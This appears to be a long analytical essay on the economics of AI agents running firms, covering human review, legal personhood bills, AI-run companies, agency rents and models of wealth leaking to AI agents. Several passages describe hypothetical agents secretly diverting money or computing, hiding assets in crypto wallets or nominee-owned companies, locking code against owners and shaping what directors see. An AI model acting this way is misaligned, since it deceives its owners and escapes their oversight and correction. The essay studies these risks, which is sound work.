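A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a rule from evolutionary game theory called the replicator dynamic, under which a strategy spreads if its payoff exceeds the average for the population. Here the strategies are two ways of running a firm, and the payoff is the growth of its sales. Let s be the market share of firms that delegate fully, and let g be the amount by which their annual growth rate exceeds that of other firms. With continuous compounding, the odds of their market share after t years are

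s/(1 − s) = (starting odds) × e^(gt)

Firms with 10 per cent of the market start at odds of 1 to 9. They reach half the market, or odds of 1 to 1, after (ln 9)/g years, which is about 2.2/g.

| Growth advantage of full delegation | Years from 10% to half the market | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 220 | 439 |
| 5 percentage points | 44 | 88 |
| 30 percentage points | 7 | 15 |

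An advantage of 30 points would transform an industry before most regulators had finished consulting on the change, while an advantage of 1 point would work slowly enough for several generations of managers to reconsider.

A firm that delegates every decision to AI competes with firms that also use AI for nearly everything but have people approve the largest decisions. Its advantage over them is probably much smaller than the total benefit of using AI. AI as a whole might add 30 points to growth, while removing human approval adds only one. A mining company that takes ten years to open a mine loses almost nothing if its directors spend a week on the decision. Removing human approval is worth more where decisions are small and frequent, as in pricing or advertising, but mistakes there are usually small too. The case for rapid delegation depends on the size of this advantage, which nobody seems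 to have measured.

The calculation also assumes that no firm changes its methods. In practice, managers copy successful rivals, so delegation could spread faster than the table shows. But the advantage might disappear once everyone can buy the same AI.

Firms that keep human oversight might not notice much as they lose market share to firms without it, just as people might not notice relative disempowerment. If firms with oversight grow at 3 per cent a year and the others at 8 per cent, sales at the firms with oversight will almost quadruple in the 44 years that their market share takes to fall to a half.

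### Does human review pay for itself?

Firms that hand decisions to AI could grow more slowly than those that don't if people catch mistakes that AI would have made. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each member of a chain of decision-makers may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The best order puts those with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors last. Hadfield and Koh expect people to make the final decision for now, but don't think this is inevitable.

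The same two probabilities determine when a useful reviewer becomes a liability. Suppose a manager corrects half of an AI agent's wrong decisions and spoils 2 per cent of its right ones. If the agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time, her review lowers the error rate to 6.8 per cent. If the agent improves until it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, her review raises the error rate to almost 3 per cent, even though she is as good at her job as before. She adds more errors than she removes once the agent's error rate falls below about 3.8 per cent, and the firm would then do better without her even if she were unpaid.

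Some experimental evidence supports this. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than combinations of people and AI. Fact-checking is a favourable case for AI, since each claim is short and there is usually a right answer, whereas a decision to enter the Brazilian market may take ten years to judge. Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious, but a reviewer who makes many small mistakes could still be worth having if she stops one that would bankrupt the company.

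Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will increasingly find it rational to use unchecked AI output, because the cost of automating a task keeps falling while checking the result is limited by human time. Suppose a $50 check catches every mistake, and one AI decision in a thousand is a mistake that costs the firm $20,000 and other people $40,000. Without the check, the average loss per decision is $20 to the firm and $60 in total. The firm skips the check because $50 is more than the $20 it would save, even though the check would prevent $60 in total losses.

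If the firm had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would pay for the check. This is why Catalini and colleagues want stronger liability rules and think good checking could become a competitive advantage. In the firms they recommend, people set the aims, machines do the work, and people check the results and take responsibility for them. This arrangement seems most likely where customers can see failures and trace them to a supplier, as when a bridge cracks, and less likely where harm is spread thinly over many people. Liability also becomes a weaker reason to check as AI improves. If mistakes fell to one in ten thousand, the average loss to everyone would be $6, and even a fully liable firm would lose money on the $50 check. Checking whether an agent is secretly working towards another goal could still be worthwhile, since a low rate of ordinary mistakes doesn't rule that out.

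Hila describes unchecked delegation to AI as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. Hila is writing about individual users, who lower the standards they all rely on when they accept AI output without checking it, but something similar could happen among firms. Two insurers might both prefer a market in which people review every large claim, yet each could win customers by dropping the reviews and cutting its premiums. Rules that bind both insurers would solve the problem, and Hila likewise thinks institutional norms can prevent the worst outcomes.

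### Can firms refuse?

Many firms earn more than the minimum they need to survive. A company with a patent or a loyal customer base can keep human managers and accept slightly lower profits, so competition between products does not force every firm to hand decisions to AI agents.

Takeovers may put more pressure on firms to drop human oversight than competition from rivals does. Suppose a listed company earns $20 million a year and would earn $25 million if it stopped paying for human oversight. If investors value it at ten times its profits, it is worth $200 million now and would be worth $250 million without the oversight. A buyer could offer $220 million, dismiss the reviewers and come out $30 million ahead. The company's high profits would not prevent this, even if they protect it from rivals. It is safer if its owners won't sell, as with many family firms, charitable foundations and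 public bodies, or if the oversight prevents losses and the buyer knows it, because then there is no extra $5 million a year to gain.

Customers, insurers and regulators may insist that a person be responsible for a firm's decisions. Insurers could reverse the move to AI agents by charging more to cover decisions that no one has reviewed. If delegation added 5 points to a firm's growth and the higher premiums took away 6, firms that delegated fully would lose market share. But insurers base premiums on past claims. If automated firms turned out to cause fewer claims, as they do in *Looking back from 2041*, insurers would eventually charge more to firms with human managers instead.

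The person who is legally responsible doesn't necessarily make the decisions either. In the same scenario, many countries still require human directors or officers in 2041, but they rely on AI for much or all of their work. Requiring a signature means a court can hold someone responsible, but a human still makes the decision only if the signatory is able to check what she is signing and the penalties are heavy enough to make her do it.

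Countries could also compete for companies by loosening their rules. In one of Critch's stories, countries with looser rules attract automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. This pressure is stronger on production than on sales, because a factory can move abroad, but a company that wants customers in a large market has to follow that market's rules wherever its factories are. A requirement for human review would therefore be easier to maintain in the United States or the European Union than in a small country that depends on exports.

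### Taking decisions back

A board that lets an AI agent set prices keeps the right to set them itself and can cancel the arrangement, usually at short notice. This is probably the best reason to doubt that delegation leads to a loss of control.

The standard reply is that people can formally keep a right after losing the ability to use it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is held by whoever controls information and initiative. If an AI system chooses which options the directors see and how to describe the trade-offs, it can have real authority even though the directors approve everything.

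Taking back control also becomes more expensive with time. Suppose an agent saves its company $10 million a year compared with human managers but wastes $12 million, so the owners would be $2 million a year better off without it. In the first year, when most of the old managers would still come back, replacing the agent might cost $5 million, which the company would recover in two and a half years. Ten years later, the company might have to rebuild whole departments at a cost of $60 million, which would take thirty years to recover, so many owners would sensibly keep the agent.

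People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of people who will be able to check AI systems later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". One company can hire experts from elsewhere, but not if every company has stopped training them.

This reply overlooks that owners can replace one AI agent with another developer's, or use the second to audit the first, without understanding the business themselves. Most shareholders today don't understand the companies they own and rely on auditors and rival managers in much the same way. Competition between developers would keep the price of doing this low. The main weakness, which Catalini and colleagues point out, is that an AI auditor may miss the same problems as the AI it is checking. Replacing or auditing the first agent also depends on that agent handing over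 the records and passwords.

Replacing every agent at once would be much harder than replacing one. In Critch's stories, people eventually want to shut down the production web, but their governments can't do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Competition explains how people could come to depend on such companies, but not why the companies' facilities would be "well-defended", as they are in the story. A government that can still cut off the companies' power and freeze their accounts is in a much stronger position. A single owner is also in a stronger position if the contracts, buildings and bank accounts are in the company's name and not the agent's.

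## Can an AI system own property?

No AI system is currently a legal person in the United States or the European Union, so everything an AI agent handles has to be in someone else's name. A legal person is a human being, company, or other entity that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI system is something that people own or rent, so its earnings belong to whoever runs it, subject to any contract with the developer.

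Several American states have written this into law or are trying to. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced them since 2022 and four that have passed them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026), however, lists Tennessee's bill as still pending. It also reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March.

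Utah's law stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI (AGORA, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, 2024). An Ohio bill goes much further and would stop AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

Few of the sponsors seem to have considered who collects the returns from AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* identifies their main motives as religious belief, child safety and keeping people accountable for harm. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the sponsor of the Oklahoma bill gives the example of a company that blames a self-driving car's crash on the software.

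In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have made the robots liable for damage they caused. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do. The Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI liability stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the people and companies that supply or use AI.

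All these rules concern legal title, but the agent at the hypothetical freight company owned nothing and still spent $8 million on its own project. Its position was insecure, because the shareholders could have sold the computers as soon as they found out. An agent could keep resources more reliably if no human had a better claim to them.

### Ways around a human owner

In Delaware and other American states, the directors of a corporation must be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, because its owners, called members, can set almost any rules for running it in a contract called the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, pointed out in 2014 that this might allow a company with no owners. One person sets up an LLC, signs an operating agreement that obliges it to follow a program's output, and then resigns as a member. The company still exists and can own a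 building, but the program controls it and nobody has a claim on its profits.

Such a company might not last long. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for the states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that the founder might be able to avoid this through the operating agreement. The act prevents an agreement from removing certain grounds for dissolution, such as fraud and illegal conduct, but a lack of members is not one of them. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Fagan still considers it uncertain whether a memberless company could lawfully continue after the grace period. A judge could reasonably interpret the 90-day limit as requiring a company to close if it doesn't find a new member. A legislature could also make that requirement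 explicit with a one-line amendment.

Wyoming and Tennessee have statutes that recognise some companies that run on software, known as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs keep their rules and funds on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and usually make decisions by a vote of their members. Arbel and colleagues think companies run by AI agents would be only a modest conceptual step beyond these statutes. However, the statutes let software replace a company's managers without making the software an owner. The legal person is the organisation, so Tennessee can recognise DAOs and deny personhood to AI without contradicting itself.

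A simpler route is to find someone willing to be the owner on paper. Many American states do not require an LLC to disclose who owns it, so an AI agent could pay a person $50,000 a year to own a company and sign whatever the agent sent. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) objects that an agent using a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. If the company had $10 million in the bank, the nominal owner could take all of it, and a court would probably support him. He might leave the money alone if he didn't know it was there or if the agent could threaten him.

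Cryptocurrency removes the need for a nominal owner. A wallet depends on a pair of linked codes called keys. Any program can generate them, and whoever has the private key can spend the money. Xu proposes a future economy in which agents earn cryptocurrency and use it to buy the computing power and electricity they run on, but describes today's agents as unable to hold assets or receive payments directly.

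A wallet would let an agent control money without legally owning it. If a thief copied the key, the agent could not sue to get the money back. But a court that ruled against the agent could not move the money without the key. The agent's operator could often get the key, because whoever runs a computer can usually read what is stored on it, although Xu suggests using secure hardware that keeps keys hidden. The agent would also have to find someone to sell it computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer customers they can hold to a contract. That seems right for large cloud companies, but a small supplier paid in advance has little need to sue.

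### Who owns an agent that another agent created?

In a 2023 column, the economist Tyler Cowen asked who owns an AI agent that another agent creates without human instructions. He suggested that nobody does, and worried that people would renounce ownership of useful agents to avoid tax while still using them.

Fagan argues that ordinary property law can supply an owner for assets an AI agent acquires. He imagines a company, Parent, Inc., which builds an agent to find inventions that would link existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. The agent finds valuable ones and doesn't report them. It cannot patent them, because American law accepts only human inventors, so it keeps them secret and sets up a new company to sell medical software based on them. Fagan assumes for the sake of argument that the law would allow this. Under a doctrine called accession, the owner of a thing also owns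 whatever is closely connected to it. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest. By the same reasoning, Parent would own the new company and its profits.

Fagan acknowledges that accession alone does not settle the matter. Unlike a calf, which needs its mother, an autonomous agent can run for years on the other side of the world from its creator. David Hume thought that one part of a compound object might count as more important because it was more separate and independent, and on that test the new company could own itself. Fagan chooses between these views on economic grounds, arguing that Parent would invest less in building such agents if it could not keep what they discovered.

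Sometimes nobody can tell where an agent came from. If it is on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give ownership to that firm. If it is on a commercial cloud, he would apply the rule of first possession, by which a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. The first person to decrypt the agent and take control of it would become its owner. This might cost more than the agent is worth, so Fagan suggests that governments or charities could offer bounties. If an agent and its wallet were worth $40,000 and gaining access to them cost $100,000, the bounty would have to be more than $60,000.

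These rules decide who is entitled to an agent, but they help only if that person can find the agent and take control of it. Fagan writes that Parent could take over the new company once it learned what had happened, provided it had access to the code. But an agent that was diverting money would have reason to hide the company and lock the code. Fagan's rules therefore seem to work better for agents that people lose by accident than for agents that are good at hiding. He notes that making AI systems legal persons would not solve this problem, because an AI that owed taxes or damages could create untraceable agents to collect money for it.

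### Companies that people own and AI systems run

Arbel and colleagues propose an AI-run company, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to give AI agents a visible way to hold assets. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to be identifiable people listed on an official register. They would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could issue more limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Whatever an agent did with a valid key would count as the company's own act, so the company could not escape liability by blaming a rogue agent. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

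An AI would own assets so that it has something to lose. Owners cannot watch everything their AI agents do. Arbel and colleagues compare punishing only the owner to holding Walmart liable for a murder by one of its employees while the employee goes free. A fine would not hurt an AI as it hurts a person, but it would leave the AI less money to buy computing power, which almost any goal requires.

An A-corp would need substantial assets for the threat of a lawsuit to deter it. Suppose an agent could gain $1 million for its company by cutting a corner, with a one-in-four chance of causing $10 million in damages. The expected cost is $2.5 million, so the agent does better by being careful. If the company had only $2 million, it could never pay the full damages. Its expected cost would fall below $1 million, and cutting the corner would be worthwhile.

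Whether a fine deters the agent also depends on what the agent wants the money for. If it only pursues profit for its owners, a fine deters it and the owners still receive all the returns. If it has other goals, a fine matters to it only insofar as it expects to spend the company's money on those goals. An owner who took out every dollar of profit would leave such an agent with little to lose. To deter agents with goals of their own, people must therefore let them use part of the returns.

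Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, because some people, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and others, such as pedestrians hit by AI-driven cars, cannot choose which AI they encounter. They think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they deal with the public. Ohio's bill would probably rule this out, because it would bar AIs from leadership positions and an A-corp is managed by an AI.

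One objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AI systems accumulate resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps should be compared with what would happen without them. Agents with no legal way to acquire resources would look for hidden ways to get them, and a steady legal income would leave agents with less to gain by going rogue. Many A-corps would also profit from an orderly legal system and so have reason to help stop any that threatened it. If A-corps still became too powerful, voters could have them taxed, keep AI out of critical sectors, or allow only A-corps with a good record to grow large.

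The point about hidden resources is persuasive, since a court can seize registered assets more easily than a wallet it doesn't know about. Relying on voters is less convincing. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the state as well as the economy, and a reply that assumes voters will stay in charge doesn't address their argument about the state.

### Should AI systems have economic rights?

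An A-corp has human owners who can wind it up. In an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argued for letting AI systems themselves hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their case rests on human self-interest. They argue that people and powerful AI systems with conflicting goals would each have reason to disable the other first, and that trade could remove this reason.

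| One side's choice | Its payoff if the other side keeps the peace | Its payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 50 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 80 | 0 |
| Attack | 70 | 20 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 20. If trade adds 30 to the value of peace, each side does better by keeping the peace as long as the other does too. Trade on these terms requires property rights, because an AI system gains nothing from a payment that its owner can take back. Even with these rights, each side would attack if it expected the other to, so peace also depends on each side trusting the other not to attack.

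Salib and Goldstein added an argument about growth in *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025). They expect AI workers that can keep their earnings and choose their jobs to produce more than AI workers that somebody owns, much as free people have been more productive than forced labourers. This comparison depends heavily on how well AI systems are aligned. Employers have to pay people because they cannot train them to want to do the work. A developer that could train an AI system to work hard for nothing would have no reason to pay it, so wages would be useful mainly where that training had failed.

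The safety argument requires people to have enough to sell, and they may not always have it. In the table, peace stops being the better choice once trade adds less than 20. People in Restrepo's model can always find work, but their labour becomes a negligible part of the economy. By then, AI systems might gain more by taking the land and energy people use than by trading with them.

Economic rights would also be hard to take back. They give an AI system a reason to remain peaceful only if it expects to keep its property, so people would have to give up the option of confiscating it. Giving up that option would be dangerous if Mowshowitz is right that AI systems allowed to own capital would end up controlling all of it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* says that legal personhood might have safety benefits, but that AI systems might also use it to accumulate power. It takes no side and advises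 legislators to avoid a lasting decision for now.

A right to keep wages would not by itself make an AI system rich. Even with full property rights, the $2-an-hour AI bookkeeper would spend all $2 on its own computing. To save anything, it would need a source of income that other copies could not undercut.

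## How could AI agents build up wealth of their own?

An AI agent whose pay only covers its running costs could still save by keeping part of a gain that its owner did not notice or did not know how to price. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that such gains could eventually move most of the world's wealth to AI agents, even if people owned all the capital at the start and peace lasted.

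A common hope is that people will do little useful work but live well on the income from machines they own. For that to last, owners would have to capture practically all the value that a fast-changing economy creates. The rest is leakage, wealth that passes from human owners to AI agents through diversion, badly priced deals, or the extra gains that economists call agency rents.

### New capital and old owners

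Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, and landowners knew roughly what a field could yield. Factories and railways were riskier but paid more, and a successful industrialist could always build more of them. Millidge argues that this let people who started with little overtake the landowners, who had held nearly all the wealth. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and thinks people whose wealth is in the old kinds may be slow to move it.

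Owners could try to get around this by holding a small piece of every company, as index funds do, so that they don't have to guess which will succeed. Millidge replies that no fund holds every company. Index funds mostly track large, established companies, while much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new ones. If a founder borrows $1 million, reinvests her profits until the company is worth $10 billion and only then sells shares to the public, a fund that buys them earns a fair return from that day on but gets none of the first $10 billion.

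So far, none of this gives money to AI agents. If the founder is an AI system that someone owns, the $10 billion belongs to the owner. Millidge's first two points explain how some human owners fall behind others, which is common.

His third point is that to keep the whole gain from an AI economy, owners would have to charge each AI agent the most it would pay to use their capital. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close to this because harvests were predictable and tenants had few alternatives to farming. But a landlord who understood wheat did not know what the same field was worth to someone who wanted to build a cotton mill on it.

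Even a monopolist may be unable to charge AI agents the full amount that its product is worth to them. For example, one company might own every data centre, and ten independent AI agents might each want an identical lease, worth $1 million to the first agent, $2 million to the second, and so on up to $10 million. If the company can't tell the agents apart, it has to set a single price, and no price brings in more than $30 million. At $6 million, five agents sign, and they keep $10 million of the $40 million that the leases are worth to them. Competing data-centre owners would charge less, so the agents would keep more.

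The result depends heavily on the agents being independent. An agent that belongs to a firm bargains for the firm, which would normally collect the agent's share of the $10 million. Whether an agent can be independent depends partly on legal ownership and partly on what an owner can find and take back.

### What happened to the aristocrats

Millidge compares people in an AI economy to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, at a time when canals and railways needed huge investments. Within one or two centuries the aristocrats were minor players at best, and in many countries this happened without a revolution.

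Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and British records mostly support the objection. Bond and Morton (2022) collected the available probate grants, which value a dead person's estate, for Britain's hereditary peers. Their paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, found that the peers' average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century. *The British aristocracy*, a summary of this research in The Conversation, puts the average at over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. On average, the peers never dropped out of the richest 1 per cent.

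Many peers seem to have managed this by moving money out of land early, which is roughly what Millidge considers so difficult. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) finds no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland after accounting for the fortunes of the rich in general.

The averages somewhat overstate how well the old families did, because Britain gave titles to rich businessmen, whose fortunes hid a decline among older peers between the wars. Hereditary peers were also only the top of a much larger landowning class. Other aristocracies may have done worse. Bond and Morton contrast the British peers with Swedish nobles, whose wealth was more modest. *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019) studies the Swedish nobles' wealth using more than 200 estates at each of four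 dates between 1750 and 1900.

Millidge's claim is about relative wealth, and the peers' history fits that better than a claim about absolute wealth. By the early twenty-first century, their estates were again worth as much as in Victorian times after adjusting for inflation, but less relative to the wealth of the country, which had grown much richer. He expects something similar for people, who might live far better than today while owning a shrinking fraction of the economy.

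The reasons for the peers' relative decline fit his argument less well. Bond and Morton mainly blame post-war politics and taxes, and other rich families also lost ground. The richest 1 per cent owned about 70 per cent of British wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. The peers' decline seems to have come more from governments and a growing middle class taking a larger share than from industrialists outwitting landlords.

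The comparison also fails on ownership, because an industrialist legally owned his profits. If the landlord had owned the industrialist outright, as a company owns its software, the landlord could have taken all of the profits. An AI agent that has an owner can build up wealth only if some of what it earns doesn't reach that owner.

### Agency rents

An agency rent is what an agent gains, beyond the pay needed to hire it, because its principal (the person it works for) cannot fully observe or control it. The standard explanation uses a human employee. Suppose a manager wants $15,000 on top of her salary to work carefully. Her project succeeds nine times in ten if she is careful and six times in ten if she is careless. Her employer can see only whether the project succeeded, so it offers a bonus for success.

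The bonus has to be at least $50,000, because care improves her chance of winning it by 30 percentage points, and 30 per cent of $50,000 is the $15,000 she wants for her trouble. A careful manager then receives $45,000 on average, and the extra $30,000 is her agency rent. If careless work succeeded eight times in ten, results would be weaker evidence of her effort, so the bonus would have to be $150,000 and her rent would be $120,000.

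Carlier and Davidson argued that only something close to perfect competition among candidates would entirely remove the rent from a job like this. They were replying to Wei Dai, who had objected in the discussion of their 2020 review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk*, that candidates might compete until the rent disappeared. They also softened a sentence that had said agents were certain to collect rents. In the example, a rival could win the job by paying the employer $30,000 in advance, but few job applicants have that much money, and an AI agent with no assets couldn't pay it either.

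An owner would rarely offer an AI agent a cash bonus. Carlier and Davidson suggest replacing the wage with anything the agent can use, such as computing power. The AI bookkeeper that billed $2 an hour and secretly used ten cents' worth of computing an hour for itself was collecting an agency rent in computing power. A million copies doing the same around the clock would collect $876 million worth of computing a year.

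Rents tend to be larger when tasks are complex and the principal can't easily judge the results. Carlier and Davidson therefore expect rents to grow if AI agents become harder to monitor, although competition between agents that are cheap to copy could keep rents down. An owner could use an auction to choose the agent with the smallest incentive problem. But copies of one model presumably all have the same incentive problem, so the auction would need bids from different models. Copies might also coordinate with one another more easily, which would make them harder to control.

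Hidden information lets an AI agent collect rent only if the agent also has a purpose its owner doesn't share. If careful work took the manager no extra effort, a bonus of one cent would make her careful, and her rent would almost vanish even though her employer still saw only the result. An AI agent with no use for spare computing power and no reason to cut corners is in the same position.

Such an agent could still be expensive. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term "agency loss" for the gap between what a principal intended and what the system did. If the freight company's agent misread an order and bought 500 lorries instead of 50, the shareholders would suffer a large agency loss. This would not count as leakage, which covers only losses that leave the agent with something, because the agent would be no richer.

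### Would smarter agents take more?

The economist Robin Hanson brought agency theory into the debate in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, his reply to a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI pushes society towards whatever is easy to measure, so companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and investors. Some AI systems also come to seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control. Hanson took this to mean that as AI improved, agency problems would grow so fast that people would end up worse off than they would have been without AI.

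Hanson finds no support in the economics of agency for the idea that smarter agents take a larger share of what they produce. He thinks it more plausible that their rents grow in proportion to their output, so if AI agents produced twice as much, they and the people they work for would each get about twice as much. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents in these models are typically modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would on average do worse with a more capable adviser.

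Regency went badly for Edward V of England, who became king at twelve in 1483 and lost the throne to his uncle and protector within three months. One king doesn't refute a claim about averages, but a young ruler could grow richer every year under a brilliant regent and never get the kingdom back, and income alone would not show that loss.

According to Carlier and Davidson, Christiano replies that his scenario never needed unusually large rents. He argues that ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, much as China's growth has made China rich while also benefiting Americans. People would be better off in absolute terms but would have a powerful new competitor, and the serious harm would come later if the two sides fought over resources. Hanson agrees that AI agents could save and collectively come to control most capital if markets and property law allowed it, but he calls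 this a well-known concern that differs from Christiano's.

Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency theory is compatible with AI agents collecting rents but is little help in estimating how large those rents would be. The models depend heavily on their assumptions and don't cover what the agent does with the money once it has been paid. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would stop using AI agents if contracts with them were unenforceable. This assumes that people would notice in time and could still manage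 without the agents.

Hanson said in the discussion that he had never called the theory strong evidence against large rents, and had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. He added that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. That seems fair as a defence against predictions of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about who ends up with the wealth. If rents stay at a steady 1 per cent of a growing economy, as his proportional rule allows, agents that save them still accumulate a fortune.

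### How a small leak compounds

A simple model shows how large that fortune could become. Let H be the wealth of people and A the wealth of AI agents, which start with nothing. All wealth earns the same return r. Each year people consume a fraction c of their wealth, and a fraction m leaks to agents, which reinvest everything. With continuous compounding, the two kinds of wealth change at these rates:

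dH/dt = (r − c − m)H

dA/dt = rA + mH

The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth, R = A/H, therefore changes at the rate

dR/dt = m + (m + c)R

The first term is the new leakage. The second arises because people spend and leak part of their wealth, so it grows more slowly than the agents' wealth. The return r has dropped out, since it raises both sides equally. Starting from zero, the ratio after t years is

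A/H = m/(m + c) × (e^((m + c)t) − 1)

If 1 per cent of human wealth leaks to AI agents each year and people consume another 2 per cent, AI wealth is about 12 per cent of human wealth after ten years and equals it after about 46 years. If people consume none of their wealth, perhaps because wages cover all their spending, AI wealth takes about 69 years to equal human wealth.

| Human wealth that leaks each year | Years until the two are equal, if people consume 2% | Years until the two are equal, if people consume nothing |
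|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 14 |
| 1% | 46 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 147 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 264 | 6,931 |

Millidge makes a similar calculation in words, arguing that a leak of even 1 per cent in each "round" of growth shrinks the original owners' share geometrically. He also guesses that established owners now capture less than half of all new value. But most of the rest goes to other people, so his guess doesn't show how much would leak to AI agents.

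The table shows that when leaks are small, human spending matters more than leakage. If people spend 2 per cent of their wealth a year, cutting the leak from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent means the crossing point takes less than six times as long to reach. If they spend nothing, it takes a hundred times as long. The first case describes an heir who lives on her investments, and it would describe most people if wages became a tiny part of income.

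The rate of return cancels out of the ratio, but it greatly affects how people live. At 10 per cent a year, people are 25 times as rich after 46 years as they were at the start, so their loss is only relative. At 2 per cent, they are more than a third poorer than when they started.

If index funds miss the fastest-growing firms, as Millidge argues, agents that invest in those firms might earn higher returns than people who hold index funds. An advantage of 3 percentage points would bring the crossing point forward from 46 years, the figure for equal returns, to 32.

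Without a leak, though, AI agents gain no wealth of their own from fast growth. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everyone tells an AI agent to earn the highest possible return, and the luckiest agents grow until a single conglomerate owns nearly everything. People still own the shares, even though agents make every investment decision, so in the model m is zero and AI wealth stays at zero. The scenario ends in extreme inequality between people whose agents did well early on and everyone else.

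### What could stop the accumulation

A tax on AI wealth could put a ceiling on the ratio. If governments take 5 per cent of it each year and spend the proceeds, then with the original leak of 1 per cent and consumption of 2 per cent,

dR/dt = 0.01 + (0.03 − 0.05)R = 0.01 − 0.02R

This is zero when R is one half. The ratio rises below that value, where new leakage outweighs the tax, and falls above it, where the tax outweighs the leakage. AI wealth therefore settles at half of human wealth, or a third of the total. The ratio has a ceiling only if the tax rate exceeds 3 per cent, the combined rate of leakage and human consumption. If governments invested the tax revenue for their citizens instead of spending it, the ratio would settle at about 0.29.

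Recovering hidden wealth has much the same effect as taxing it. If owners recovered 5 per cent of the agents' wealth each year, a hidden dollar would last twenty years on average. The ratio would then settle at 0.5 if the owners spent what they recovered, or at 0.29 if they invested it. This would work even if auditors were slow to catch an agent, as long as they could catch it eventually.

The original result assumes that agents can keep what they gain and that nobody takes the wealth back. Carlier and Davidson note that some AI systems will be switched off when they finish a task, which limits their ability to carry gains from one period to the next. An agent that runs for years and controls a cryptocurrency wallet has a much better chance of keeping its gains.

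Agents would also need the goal of accumulating wealth. If agents managed all human wealth in equal shares, and one in a thousand took 10 per cent of its share each year, humans would lose only 0.01 per cent of their wealth a year. An agent that took 10 per cent would also be fairly easy to notice. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build agents with long-term purposes of their own, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. Some readers disagreed, arguing that employees who can work towards distant goals are worth more. But a firm can want an agent that plans ten years ahead for the firm without wanting one that plans for itself. If developers could reliably supply the first kind, this loss of wealth would stop.

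Agents that spent their money would also accumulate less. If they spent 4 per cent of their wealth each year on projects that earned nothing, AI wealth would level off when it equalled human wealth. That wealth might also be split among thousands of agents with conflicting aims, so they would not necessarily act as one bloc.

The least realistic assumption may be that the leak stays constant while owners do nothing about it. But an owner who discovers a leak won't always want to stop it. If an agent adds three percentage points to the return on her wealth and takes one for itself, she still earns two points more than she did without it. She would gain by replacing it only if she could find an honest agent that added more than two.

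## Do markets restrain AI agents that divert resources?

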